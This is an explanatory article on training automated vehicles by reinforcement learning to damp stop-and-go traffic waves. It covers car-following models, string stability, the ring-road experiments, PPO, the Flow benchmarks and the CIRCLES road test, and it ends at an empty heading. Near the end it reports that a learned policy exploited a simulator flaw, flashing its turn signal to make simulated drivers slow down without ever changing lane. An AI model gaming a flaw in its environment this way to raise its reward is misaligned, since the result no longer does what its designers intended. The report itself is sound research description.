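# Deep reinforcement learning for mixed-autonomy traffic control: what learned policies can and cannot be trusted to do

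## What is mixed-autonomy traffic, and why do jams form where nothing blocks the road?

Mixed-autonomy traffic is road traffic in which some vehicles are automated and people drive the rest. In this field, a vehicle counts as an automated vehicle (AV) if a controller sets its speed, and sometimes its steering, even if a person sits at the wheel. This includes cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC), a factory-fitted system that holds a set speed and keeps a set gap to the car ahead. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on the road that are automated.

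Since about 2017 researchers have trained such vehicles by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its driving by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to maximize a numerical reward. The goal is to improve the surrounding traffic by weakening stop-and-go waves, lowering fuel use, or moving more vehicles per hour on the same road. In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium ran the largest road test of traffic-smoothing vehicles as of 2023, with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers used in the test.

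The term "mixed autonomy" comes from *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), which placed it between two cases that engineers had studied more. In isolated autonomy, there are too few AVs to affect the traffic around them, and one can judge each against a good human driver. In full autonomy, every vehicle is automated and the main problem is coordination. The long transition between the two is harder to analyse because the controller acts on only a few vehicles, observes only part of the road and has to deal with human drivers. It also needs a different measure of performance, such as the average speed of all vehicles, not just the automated ones.

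Highway operators already try to control traffic from fixed points. They post variable speed limits on overhead signs, which an advanced system needs every 500 to 1,000 metres, and they meter the flow at on-ramps. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) proposed using a few controlled cars within the traffic to influence everyone behind them. They compared this to traffic measurement, where satellite positions from 3 to 5 percent of vehicles are enough to estimate conditions across a large road network.

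### Waves on open roads and on a ring

The main target of this control is the stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road, often with no obstacle at its origin. Cars join the band at its upstream end, crawl or stop, and accelerate away at its downstream end, so the band moves backwards even though the cars move forward. According to *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025), these waves travel at 10 to 20 kilometres per hour and can hold their shape for tens of kilometres. Traffic leaves them at a rate up to 25 percent below the road's capacity.

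Stop-and-go waves are also more complicated than the textbook picture. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) traced the waves in 47 hours of camera data from 6.75 kilometres of Interstate 24 and found that they merge and split several times per wave on average.

Most congestion does have a visible cause. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing examined about 100 breakdowns on German freeways and noted that in most cases traffic breaks down just upstream of a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp, a closed lane or a climb. Even there, the slow traffic next to the bottleneck is often fairly even, and the oscillations appear further upstream. Something in the driving itself seems to turn a slowdown into waves.

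In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that traffic can jam without a bottleneck. They put 22 cars on a single-lane circle 230 metres round, about one car every 10.5 metres, with no ramps or hills, and asked the drivers to go at a steady 30 kilometres per hour. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave formed and moved backwards round the circle. Some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 kilometres per hour to catch the car in front, according to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*. The group's 2009 paper, *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues), reports that the jam formed roughly ten minutes after the even start.

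*An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics release on the experiment, suggested estimating a road's critical density and, on toll roads, admitting only as many cars as the road can handle. Mixed-autonomy control changes how a few of the cars drive, without limiting how many there are.

### How a small braking event grows

Late reactions explain the jam on the ring. If the car ahead drops suddenly from 10 to 9 metres per second, a driver who keeps a time gap (the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed) of 1.24 seconds needs 1.24 metres less room at the new speed. Until the driver slows down, the distance shrinks by one metre each second. A driver who matches the new speed after one second still has enough room, but one who takes two seconds ends up 0.76 metres too close and has to go slower than 9 metres per second for a while to restore the gap. The next driver then follows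 a car that has slowed by more than the first one did and, reacting just as late, has to slow down even more.

Slow reaction is the best established cause of growing waves, but Ehrhardt and Tordeux (2024), in *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models*, also list random fluctuations in driving and differences between drivers.

Traffic is string stable if a small speed change shrinks as it passes from car to car. This is stricter than local stability, which requires only that each car settles to a steady speed behind a leader moving at constant speed. A line of locally stable drivers can still amplify a disturbance as it passes from car to car. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) also describes overdamped string stability, a stricter condition in which the disturbance must fade without oscillating.

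Putting numbers on this takes a car-following model, a formula that gives a driver's acceleration from speed, gap and the speed of the car ahead. Researchers most often let the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and his co-authors set out in the paper on German freeways, stand in for human drivers:

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/s)²)

D = s₀ + max(0, v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)))

Here v is the car's speed, s the space gap (bumper to bumper) and Δv the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead, so that Δv is positive when the car is closing in. D is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The other six symbols are constants, which Jang and colleagues set as follows for the simulated human drivers in CIRCLES:

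| Symbol | Meaning | CIRCLES value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 35 m/s |
| T | desired time gap | 1.24 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1.3 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² |
| δ | exponent that governs how acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 |
| s₀ | gap kept at standstill | 2 m |

The first two terms in the bracket make the driver accelerate towards v₀. The last makes the driver brake when the actual gap is shorter than the desired gap. The part of D that contains Δv lengthens the desired gap when the car is closing in, so a driver approaching a stationary obstacle brakes at roughly the comfortable rate b. When all cars travel at the same constant speed, the acceleration is zero, and solving for s gives the equilibrium gap, (s₀ + v·T) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ).

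The stability test uses three slopes of the acceleration formula at that equilibrium. Write f_s for the change in acceleration per metre of extra gap, f_v for the change per metre per second of extra own speed, and f_r for the change per metre per second of closing speed. The first is positive and the other two are negative. In the form that Ehrhardt and Tordeux give, translated into these symbols, small disturbances do not grow if

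f_v²/2 + |f_v|·|f_r| ≥ f_s

One can see where this comes from by letting the car ahead vary its speed in a small, regular rhythm with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed then swings in the same rhythm, and the squared ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is

(f_s² + ω²·f_r²) / ((f_s − ω²)² + ω²·(|f_v| + |f_r|)²)

This exceeds 1 when ω² is less than twice the amount by which f_s exceeds the left side of the test. Slow oscillations therefore grow if f_s is larger than the left side, and no oscillations grow otherwise. In driving terms, reacting to the gap amplifies waves, while reacting to one's own speed and the speed of the car ahead damps them.

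With the CIRCLES constants the test comes out like this:

| Speed | Equilibrium gap | f_v | f_r | Left side | f_s | Small waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 14.4 m | −0.226 | −0.556 | 0.151 | 0.179 | grow |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 28.4 m | −0.135 | −0.538 | 0.0818 | 0.0819 | almost neutral |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 38.4 m | −0.126 | −0.452 | 0.065 | 0.050 | shrink |

These simulated drivers amplify disturbances in dense, slow traffic and damp them at motorway speed, with the change at about 20 metres per second. The CIRCLES team designed them this way because it wanted stand-ins for human drivers that pass waves on. At 10 metres per second, the oscillation that grows most has a period of about 40 seconds. Each car enlarges it by just under 1 percent, so over 100 cars it grows by a factor of 2.6.

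The test covers only very small disturbances, so hard braking can start a wave even in traffic that passes it. It also assumes identical drivers. Ehrhardt and Tordeux show that when drivers differ in how strongly they respond, f_s must be multiplied by the average of one over each driver's response strength, an average dominated by drivers who respond weakly. If half the drivers respond at half strength and the other half at one and a half times, the factor is 1.33. At 25 metres per second, f_s then rises from 0.050 to 0.067, above the 0.065 on the left, so traffic that passed comfortably with identical drivers now fails the test.

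### One controlled car among twenty

Stern and colleagues repeated the Japanese ring experiment in Arizona to test whether a single car could smooth out the stop-and-go waves. Their track was 260 metres around, to make room for larger American cars, and held 21 or 22 vehicles. One was a self-driving test car whose speed a computer could control while a trained driver steered. University employees drove the others and were told to drive as if in rush hour and to emphasize catching up when a gap opened, which kept them from smoothing the waves themselves. A camera at the centre tracked every car, and plug-in loggers recorded fuel use. Each run lasted 7 to 10 minutes, and the team let a wave persist for at least 45 seconds before intervening.

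There were three experiments. In experiment A, the car ran a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper, which holds a chosen speed unless safety requires a lower one. In B, a trained driver did much the same by eye, after being told to average 14 and later 16 miles per hour. In both, the target speed came from outside the car. In C, the controller set its own target by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares the interval when the wave first appeared with the best interval under control.

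| Measure | A (21 cars) | B (21 cars) | C (22 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

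The calming effect is hard to doubt, because it appeared in all three runs, and in A and B the wave came back when the car returned to ordinary driving. The effect depended on the target speed. Experiment A worked best at 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. At 8.0, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and the waves returned.

The gains in throughput (vehicles passing a point per hour) are less certain. The 14 percent gain in A comes from the best of several settings, and that run's highest figure, 2,133 vehicles per hour, was measured after the team had switched the controller off. In C, throughput was 2,160 vehicles per hour before the wave appeared and never returned to that level under control. The results, from one reported run of each set-up, suggest that one car in about twenty can sharply cut speed swings, braking and fuel use on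 a ring, but may or may not increase throughput.

### Why a few cars can be enough, and what it costs

Because waves grow slowly from car to car, one controlled car can cancel the growth added by many human drivers. If each driver adds about 1 percent to a small wave, as in the worked example, twenty in a row add about 21 percent. A controlled car behind them cancels that growth if it passes on less than about five sixths of the wave that reaches it. Everyone further back, including the next controlled car, then gets a smaller wave than they otherwise would.

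To do this, the controlled car needs a larger gap. Suppose the car ahead is about to slow from 10 to 6 metres per second for ten seconds, which will put it 40 metres behind where it would have been. If the controlled car has 40 metres of gap beyond its normal 14, it can keep driving at 10 metres per second while the gap shrinks, and the drivers behind it don't have to brake during that time. It can build up those 40 metres beforehand by driving at 9 metres per second for 40 seconds. Its followers then slow by 1 metre per second instead of 4, and nobody arrives later. In simulation, the cars that Jang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning likewise opened larger gaps than the simulated human drivers did, and used them to absorb slowdowns.

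This strategy looks better on a ring than it would on an open road, because on a ring the line of cars behind the controlled car ends just ahead of it. On an open road the line continues, and the disturbance caused by the controlled car slowing down can grow. Nishi (2019), in *Theoretical conditions for restricting secondary jams in jam-absorption driving scenarios*, worked out when this disturbance grows for a single car that slows down ahead of a jam so that fewer vehicles reach it. To avoid starting a new jam in an endless line of IDM drivers, the absorbing car has to stay above the speed at which traffic becomes string stable, which is 20.13 metres per second with the constants he used. In simulations with 100,000 cars, absorption caused no new jam when traffic had been moving at 26 metres per second, but caused two when it had been moving at 20.5.

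He and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to answer. An early theoretical analysis found that absorption works only while the flow into the wave is below the road's capacity, and they doubt that this holds for waves that sustain themselves for many kilometres. There is some evidence against this objection from the 100-car test on Interstate 24. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one car driving differently in one of the highway's four lanes reduced the speed oscillations around it.

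Stern and colleagues warned that on a multi-lane road a large gap may encourage lane changes, which can themselves start waves. In Nishi's analysis, cars that move into the gap prolong the jam, so the absorbing car has to slow down further, which makes a secondary jam more likely. The 40-metre gap in the example would hold two or three cars at ordinary spacing. Each car that cuts in shortens the gap, and if the controlled car then slows down to restore it, the drivers behind have to brake, which the gap was meant to prevent.

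## How is a vehicle trained to improve the traffic around it?

On the Arizona ring, people wrote the controlled car's driving rule by hand, and in the most successful run they also had to supply its target speed. In reinforcement learning, researchers instead specify what the car can observe, which commands it can give and which number it should maximize, and an algorithm searches for the driving rule.

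Researchers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the traffic and the car's current action. "Partially observable" means that the car's sensors detect only part of that state.

| Part of the definition | In traffic terms |
|---|---|
| State | positions, speeds and lanes of all vehicles at one instant |
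| Observation | what the AV receives, such as its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the space gap |
| Action | the AV's command, usually an acceleration, sometimes also a lane change |
| Transition | how the simulator gets from one state to the next, typically 0.1 seconds later, using a car-following model plus random noise for the human drivers |
| Reward (r) | a number computed after every step, such as the average speed of all vehicles |
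| Discount (γ) | a number, usually just below 1, that shrinks the weight of later rewards |

The policy is the function that turns observations into commands, here a neural network with adjustable weights θ. Training looks for the weights that give the highest expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count in training. With γ = 0.999 and ten steps per second, a reward that arrives 69 seconds later counts half as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, the weight halves every 7 seconds, so if leaving a gap improves traffic half a minute later, that reward counts only 5 percent as much as an immediate one. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022) tuned only this training setting in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trying values from 0.9 to 0.9999.

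The algorithm needs no formula for the transition, only a simulator that it can run forward from a starting state. This is the main argument for the method, because a simulator can cover car-following, lane changes and intersections together. Traffic theory describes these with different kinds of mathematics, and Wu and colleagues point out that almost no theoretical work combines them. But researchers who use the method give up the proofs of stability and safety that classical control can offer for simpler models.

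### One round of training

A run begins with every car, including the one that will become the AV, following the human-driver model until waves form. Then the network takes over the AV. It receives an observation ten times a second, for example 5 metres per second for the AV, 4 for the car ahead and a gap of 9 metres. It outputs a bell curve over accelerations, perhaps centred on −0.3 metres per second squared, and the program draws one value at random from it. Without the random draw, the data would hold only one response to each situation, with no alternatives to compare it with. The simulator then works out what the human drivers do, moves every car by one step and computes the reward.

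After a batch of such runs, the algorithm has to judge which commands were better than usual. For this it normally trains a second network, the value function V, which predicts the total discounted reward still to come. Suppose V predicts 100 now and 101 one step later, and the reward in between is 0.5. With γ = 0.999, the step went better than predicted by

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now) = 0.5 + 100.9 − 100 = 1.4

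The advantage Â of a command is the sum of this surprise and the later ones, with each successive surprise multiplied by one more factor of γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A positive advantage means things went better than expected after the command.

The simplest update, the plain policy gradient, changes the weights so that commands with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If the algorithm takes many such steps on the same batch, the policy can move so far that the batch no longer describes it, and performance collapses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits this. Write ρ for the probability of a command under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that collected the data. PPO maximises the average, over all steps in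 the batch, of

min( ρ·Â , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the AV braked gently and the advantage was +2. Making that command 10 percent more likely raises the term from 2 to 2.2, and making it 20 percent more likely raises it to 2.4. The term stays at 2.4 beyond that, so a larger change gains nothing. If the advantage was −2, making the command less likely raises the term only until the ratio falls to 0.8. The limit does not apply when earlier steps on the batch have made the bad command more likely. If they have made it 50 percent more likely, the term is −3, unclipped, and the update can raise it by making the command less likely again.

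Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, none involving traffic, with three training runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training without any limit averaged −0.39 because it ended far below the random policy on one task. With ε at 0.1 and 0.3, clipping averaged 0.76 and 0.70, so the method tolerates some mis-tuning.

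The clip removes the incentive for a large change but does not forbid one. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), sets an explicit limit on how much the policy may change per update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clip as an approximation of that limit that avoids TRPO's heavy second-order computation. PPO has become the usual choice in mixed-autonomy work, but Wu et al. and Yan et al. both used TRPO.

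After each update, the algorithm discards the batch and collects a new one with the new weights. Yan and colleagues needed at most 200 rounds of 40 to 45 runs each, which took less than three hours on a 48-core machine.

### Many cars, one network

In single-agent training, one AV learns while every other car follows a fixed model. With several AVs, one network could receive the whole state and command all of them, as Wu and colleagues did with 3 to 11 AVs on a ring. But the number of possible joint commands grows exponentially with the number of AVs. If each AV can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate, ten AVs have 59,049 combinations.

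Usually, all AVs share one set of weights, and each applies them to its own observations. The probability of a joint command is then the product of the probabilities of the individual commands, and every car's experience contributes to the same update. The cars still drive differently because they observe different things. Yan and colleagues found that AVs coordinated better when they could choose only among fixed braking, no acceleration and fixed acceleration, even though this ruled out fine adjustments.

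Even with shared weights, the other AVs are part of the traffic each AV learns from, and their behaviour changes with every update. What an AV learned about its surroundings in one round may not hold in the next. Yan and colleagues expect this to do little harm if the policy changes slowly, a single acceleration has little effect on the traffic, and AVs are rare.

The problem is worse for algorithms that store and reuse old experience than for PPO, which discards each batch after use. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, trained 20 to 200 AVs with TD3, one such algorithm, at a simulated bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. The stored samples recorded how traffic responded when the other AVs were running older weights. The researchers did not use a known remedy, which is to give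 the network that estimates future reward the observations and commands of all AVs during training. To their surprise, the training worked anyway.

### Rewards that arrive hundreds of steps later

In the earlier example, the controlled car drove at 9 metres per second instead of 10 for 40 seconds to build up a gap before a slowdown, which takes 400 commands at ten steps per second. During that time, the car and its followers go slightly slower, so a reward based on average speed falls. The benefit comes only once the slowdown arrives, and meanwhile the simulated human drivers have been speeding up and braking with random noise. Jang and colleagues note that AV commands sometimes need hundreds of steps to have a meaningful effect on the reward, which makes it hard to tell whether a given command helped.

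A discount close to 1 is necessary here but doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.999, a reward 400 steps away keeps 67 percent of its weight, but the effects of everything else that happened in between also keep most of theirs, which adds noise. Setting λ below 1 reduces this noise but also the weight of the distant reward. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, a prediction error 400 steps later has a weight below one billionth in the advantage estimate. The algorithm can then credit the early commands only if the value function learns to assign a higher value to a large gap ahead of a slowdown.

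Researchers disagree about whether to use a value function. Yan and colleagues dropped it and summed the rewards that followed each command. They argue that predicting the reward of a whole traffic system would require the whole state, which is awkward to encode when the number of cars varies, and that a value function adds many settings to tune. Jang and colleagues kept the value function and gave it extra information that the car will not have on the road. This is possible because the value function is used only during training.

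With many AVs, it is also hard to tell whose command earned the reward. Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded their AVs for the flow out of the bottleneck, a single number for up to 200 cars. When a car holds back to let others merge, its effect on that number comes only many seconds later, mixed with the effects of all the other cars.

One remedy for long delays is to make decisions less often. Jang and colleagues describe a two-level design in which an upper network sets a desired speed and a lower network chooses the accelerations to reach it. If the upper network decides every ten seconds, a 40-second delay spans four of its decisions instead of 400. In simulation, this design let AVs open gaps large enough to stop waves from spreading, but CIRCLES did not use it on the road.

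### Flow and the ring-road experiment

Flow, which Wu and colleagues first released in 2017, made such experiments routine. This open-source program connects SUMO, the common open-source microsimulation (a simulation that moves every vehicle separately), to RLlib, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms that can spread training over many processors. Flow builds the road, starts SUMO, passes observations to the neural network, sends the network's commands back to SUMO as speeds and computes the reward. Users can change the road layout, driver model, observations or reward separately. They can also put a hand-written controller in the same car in the same traffic, which makes it easier to compare with a learned one.

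Its best-known test was a simulated version of the Japanese and Arizona rings. Twenty-two cars, each 5 metres long, drove round a single lane, one of them an AV and the other 21 following the IDM with random noise. The constants differ from those of CIRCLES:

- free-road speed 30 m/s
- desired time gap 1 s
- maximum acceleration 1 m/s²
- comfortable braking 1.5 m/s²
- exponent 4
- standstill gap 2 m

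These settings determine the uniform-flow speed, which is the best steady speed the human drivers could reach together. On a 260-metre ring, the cars occupy 110 metres, which leaves 150 metres, or 6.8 metres per car. At low speeds the equilibrium gap is very nearly the 2-metre standstill gap plus one second of travel, so the speed is about 6.8 − 2 = 4.8 metres per second, or 17 kilometres per hour. Wu and colleagues give it as 4.82 metres per second. Left alone, the drivers don't hold this speed. In the stability test from the previous section, the left side is 0.213 at this speed and f_s is 0.293, so small waves grow.

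| Ring length | Gap per car | Uniform-flow speed | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 m | 4.5 m | 2.5 m/s | shortest test ring |
| 220 m | 5.0 m | 3.0 m/s | shortest training ring |
| 260 m | 6.8 m | 4.8 m/s | length of the Arizona track |
| 270 m | 7.3 m | 5.3 m/s | longest training ring |
| 290 m | 8.2 m | 6.2 m/s | longest test ring |

The AV observed its own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and its distance to that car, but not the length of the ring. The length was chosen at random between 220 and 270 metres for each training run, so a policy that always drove at one fixed speed would have done badly on most rings. The AV's network took control 75 seconds into each 300-second run, to give a wave time to form. The reward combined the average speed of all vehicles with a penalty on acceleration.

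Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of network. One had no memory and two layers of three units each, about 30 parameters in total. The other was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with five units, which can carry information from one step to the next. Training with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 took six million steps, about a week of simulated driving, and ran in six hours on three ordinary processors.

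Both networks removed the waves and brought the traffic close to the uniform-flow speed at every density in the training range, and also on shorter and longer rings not used in training. The results are averages over the last 100 seconds of ten runs per density. The GRU reached the steady speed fastest, but the network without memory ended up almost as close to the uniform-flow speed. Networks trained with noise-free human drivers still calmed traffic with noisy ones.

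The comparison with hand-written rules needs more care. The highest fixed speed at which FollowerStopper removed the waves on the 260-metre ring was 4.15 metres per second, 14 percent below uniform flow. At a steady 4.15, the 21 human drivers need only 129 of the 150 free metres, so the AV leaves about 21 metres of unused road in front of it. On shorter rings the same setting is almost bound to fail. Uniform flow at 230 metres is 3.45 metres per second, and a car with a target of 4.15 cannot hold back traffic that is slower than that. Wu and colleagues did not carefully tune FollowerStopper in their study. The other rule, the self-averaging controller from the third Arizona run, also worked well only on rings at least as long as the 260-metre ring they had set it for.

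Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment using new code, with 22 cars on rings of 230 to 270 metres, the same kind of observations and no penalty on acceleration. The learned policy again settled at a steady speed and ended the waves. They then made a stricter comparison, against a one-line rule that drives at a constant target speed, tuned for each ring length. The network came close to this rule but did not beat it. On a ring, then, the network learned to find the right steady speed from three local measurements, without being given the density. The two studies share several authors, so the second is a check on the software and the reward more than an independent replication.

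Uniform flow is a benchmark for this one set of drivers, and AVs can exceed it by following more closely than people do. A single AV raises the speed only a little. If it kept a gap of only 2 metres on the 260-metre ring, the other cars would speed up to about 5.0 metres per second. More AVs have a larger effect. On a 230-metre ring, Wu and colleagues reached 3.70 metres per second with 3 AVs and 4.44 with 11, against a uniform flow of 3.45. The AVs drove close together in a row, which left more road for the other vehicles. They received the positions and speeds of all vehicles, which made their task much easier than driving on three measurements.

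### The two CIRCLES controllers

The Flow researchers went on to work on real highways in the CIRCLES project (Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing). A CAV is a connected and automated vehicle, and "Lagrangian" means that the control moves with the traffic instead of acting from a fixed point on the road. The CIRCLES Consortium lists Flow among its products. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page lists Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote Flow, as principal investigator, and says the project ran from January 2020 to December 2023 with funding from the US Department of Energy. The other universities were Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden, and the carmaker Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation took part in the road test.

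CIRCLES trained its controllers with single-agent PPO in a one-lane simulator that the team wrote instead of using SUMO. A full simulation of the highway would have needed long calibration (adjusting its parameters until its traffic matches measured traffic) and would have run slowly with hundreds or thousands of cars. In the one-lane simulator, the first car replays a speed recording from a real drive on Interstate 24, followed by the AV and then 24 IDM drivers. The recorded car drives the same way whatever the AV does, so the AV can learn to absorb waves that reach it but, unlike on a ring, cannot affect the traffic they come from. After training, the team could copy the same network into any number of cars.

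The first of the two controllers outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared, as in most simulation studies. Hand-written rules can override it when the gap becomes very small or very large. Its observations include the three from the ring experiment, and target speeds from a central server that estimates traffic conditions further down the road. Its reward depends mainly on how much fuel the AV and the cars behind it burn.

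The second controller adjusts the set speed and gap setting of the car's stock ACC system, which then determines the acceleration. The gap setting has three levels, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. To open a larger gap than the longest setting allows, the controller has to set a speed below that of the traffic ahead and wait for the gap to grow. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that working through the ACC gives the policy less control over the car, and they had to build an approximate model of the ACC into the training simulator.

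The road test used the indirect ACC version because nearly 100 of the available cars could run it, while only a few accepted direct acceleration commands.

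## What have learned policies achieved in simulation?

In simulation, learned policies have beaten simulated human drivers on most types of road that researchers have tried, often by tens of percent. The share of AVs they need varies widely. Where lanes merge, one AV in every ten cars can be enough for a large gain. At intersections without traffic lights, policies have needed between a third and nine tenths of cars to be AVs to match the performance of traffic lights. The weakest results come from a test on hundreds of intersections, where standard algorithms often did worse than the simulated humans.

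### Eleven standard tasks

The ring-road experiment showed that one learned AV could remove waves on a closed loop, but researchers who wanted to compare methods on other roads first had to rebuild each other's simulations. To fix this, Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, released a set of standard problems in Flow. There are eleven variants, and according to Robohub's *Autonomous vehicles for social good*, a single computer controls the chosen vehicles and traffic lights in all of them. The problems use four kinds of road:

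- **Figure-eight:** 14 cars circulate on a one-lane track that crosses itself at an intersection without lights.
- **Merge:** cars from an on-ramp join a highway and set off stop-and-go waves.
- **Bottleneck:** four lanes narrow to two and then to one, or eight lanes to four and then to two.
- **Grid:** streets cross in a three-by-three or five-by-five pattern, and the computer switches the traffic lights.

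A poster on the same work by Vinitsky and colleagues gives results for four training algorithms, each averaged over 40 runs. The table compares the results of the best of the four with those for the same road without learned control.

| Task and measure | AVs | No learned control | Best learned result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight, average speed | 1 of 14 | 4.2 m/s | 8.2 m/s | +95% |
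| | 7 of 14 | 4.2 m/s | 6.4 m/s | +52% |
| | 14 of 14 | 4.2 m/s | 6.0 m/s | +43% |
| Merge, average speed | 10% | 7.4 m/s | 15.0 m/s | +103% |
| | 25% | 7.4 m/s | 17.3 m/s | +134% |
| | 33% | 7.4 m/s | 17.3 m/s | +134% |
| Bottleneck 4-2-1, vehicles per hour | 10% | 1,023 | 1,360 | +33% |
| Same, with lane changes | 10% | 1,135 | 1,378 | +21% |
| Bottleneck 8-4-2, vehicles per hour | 10% | 1,889 | 2,324 | +23% |
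| Grid 3×3, average delay | lights only | 280 s | 270 s | −4% |
| Grid 5×5, average delay | lights only | 276 s | 274 s | −1% |

Picking the best of four algorithms for each task makes the method look better than it is. PPO was not the best in any of the eleven tasks, and in both grids PPO and TRPO increased the average delay to 296 seconds. Evolution strategies was the best in seven tasks. It changes all the network's weights at random and moves them in the directions that raise the score of a whole run. That may help here because it doesn't require working out which of hundreds of earlier commands earned a reward.

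On the figure-eight, a single AV reached 8.2 metres per second, and adding more AVs lowered the speed. The road cannot be the reason, because 13 of the 14 AVs could in principle drive like the simulated humans while the other drove as the single AV had. The algorithms failed to find this solution when they had to choose 14 accelerations at once.

At the bottleneck, AVs raised outflow by 243 to 435 vehicles per hour on average, but outflow varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 190 to 320. A single run with AVs could therefore have lower outflow than a single run without them.

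*CoMAL* (2024), which applies language models to mixed-autonomy traffic, still cites these tasks as the field's benchmark for comparing algorithms.

### One recipe for six roads

Early results like these relied on hand-tuning. On the figure-eight, for example, the reward penalized any departure from a target speed chosen by the researchers. Yan and colleagues avoided this kind of tuning by using the objective itself as the reward (average speed on closed roads, outflow on open ones). They applied the same small network and training method to six roads. On each road, they trained one policy across a range of traffic densities without giving the AVs the density as an input. The gain over simulated human driving was typically 15 to 60 percent.

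| Road | AVs | What the simulated humans did | What the AVs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ring | 1 of 22 | formed waves | hold a steady speed |
| Double ring (two lanes) | 1 of 44 | formed waves in both lanes | hold a steady speed and flash the turn signal |
| Figure-eight | 1 of 14 | crossed one at a time, as at a stop sign | slow down until all the others line up behind, then lead them round in one line |
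| On-ramp | 10% of highway cars | braked for merging cars, which sent waves upstream | hold back highway cars early so that cars merge at higher speed |
| Bottleneck, 4-2-1 | 20% | stopped and took turns at the merge | let cars through in groups |
| Intersection without lights | 33% | crossed in turn | let cars through in groups, in step with the opposite lane |

In the bottleneck, a learned policy helps only when inflow is high. Below 2,200 vehicles per hour, the simulated humans merge without slowing down, and the learned AVs drive much as they do. Above that, cars from the merging lanes almost stop and take turns, and outflow falls. Yan and colleagues turned the learned behaviour into a hand-written rule. An AV near the merge stops while human drivers are coming up close behind in the other lane, and goes once the next car there is another AV. At an inflow of 2,600 vehicles per hour, this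 rule raised outflow from 1,476 to 1,787, or 21 percent. The network did about as well as the rule at most inflows.

In 2020, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues simulated a bottleneck modeled on a scaled-down San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge. Their learned policies raised throughput by 20 percent when 5 percent of vehicles were AVs and by 33 percent when 40 percent were, so the first few AVs brought most of the gain. The researchers also tuned a hand-written feedback controller, but it did worse and lost its advantage as soon as the penetration rate changed.

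Yan and colleagues wrote such a rule for each of their six roads, with one or two tuned numbers, and let it use information the network did not have. The rule and the network performed about equally on the single ring, figure-eight, on-ramp and bottleneck. In these cases, training mainly discovered a strategy that engineers can then write down in a few lines.

The network was clearly better in the other two cases, the intersection and the double ring. At the intersection, a rule with fixed phases sometimes lapsed into letting cars cross one by one. In the double ring, the policy exploited a flaw in SUMO that made simulated drivers in the inner lane slow down whenever the AV in the outer lane signalled to move in. The AV smoothed the waves in the inner lane by signalling at the right moments, without ever changing lane. Yan and colleagues point out that real drivers may also slow down for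 a car that signals, but are unlikely to keep doing so if it never moves over. An AV rewarded only for its own speed also flickered its signal, but this had no effect on the other lane.

### Automated cars as traffic lights

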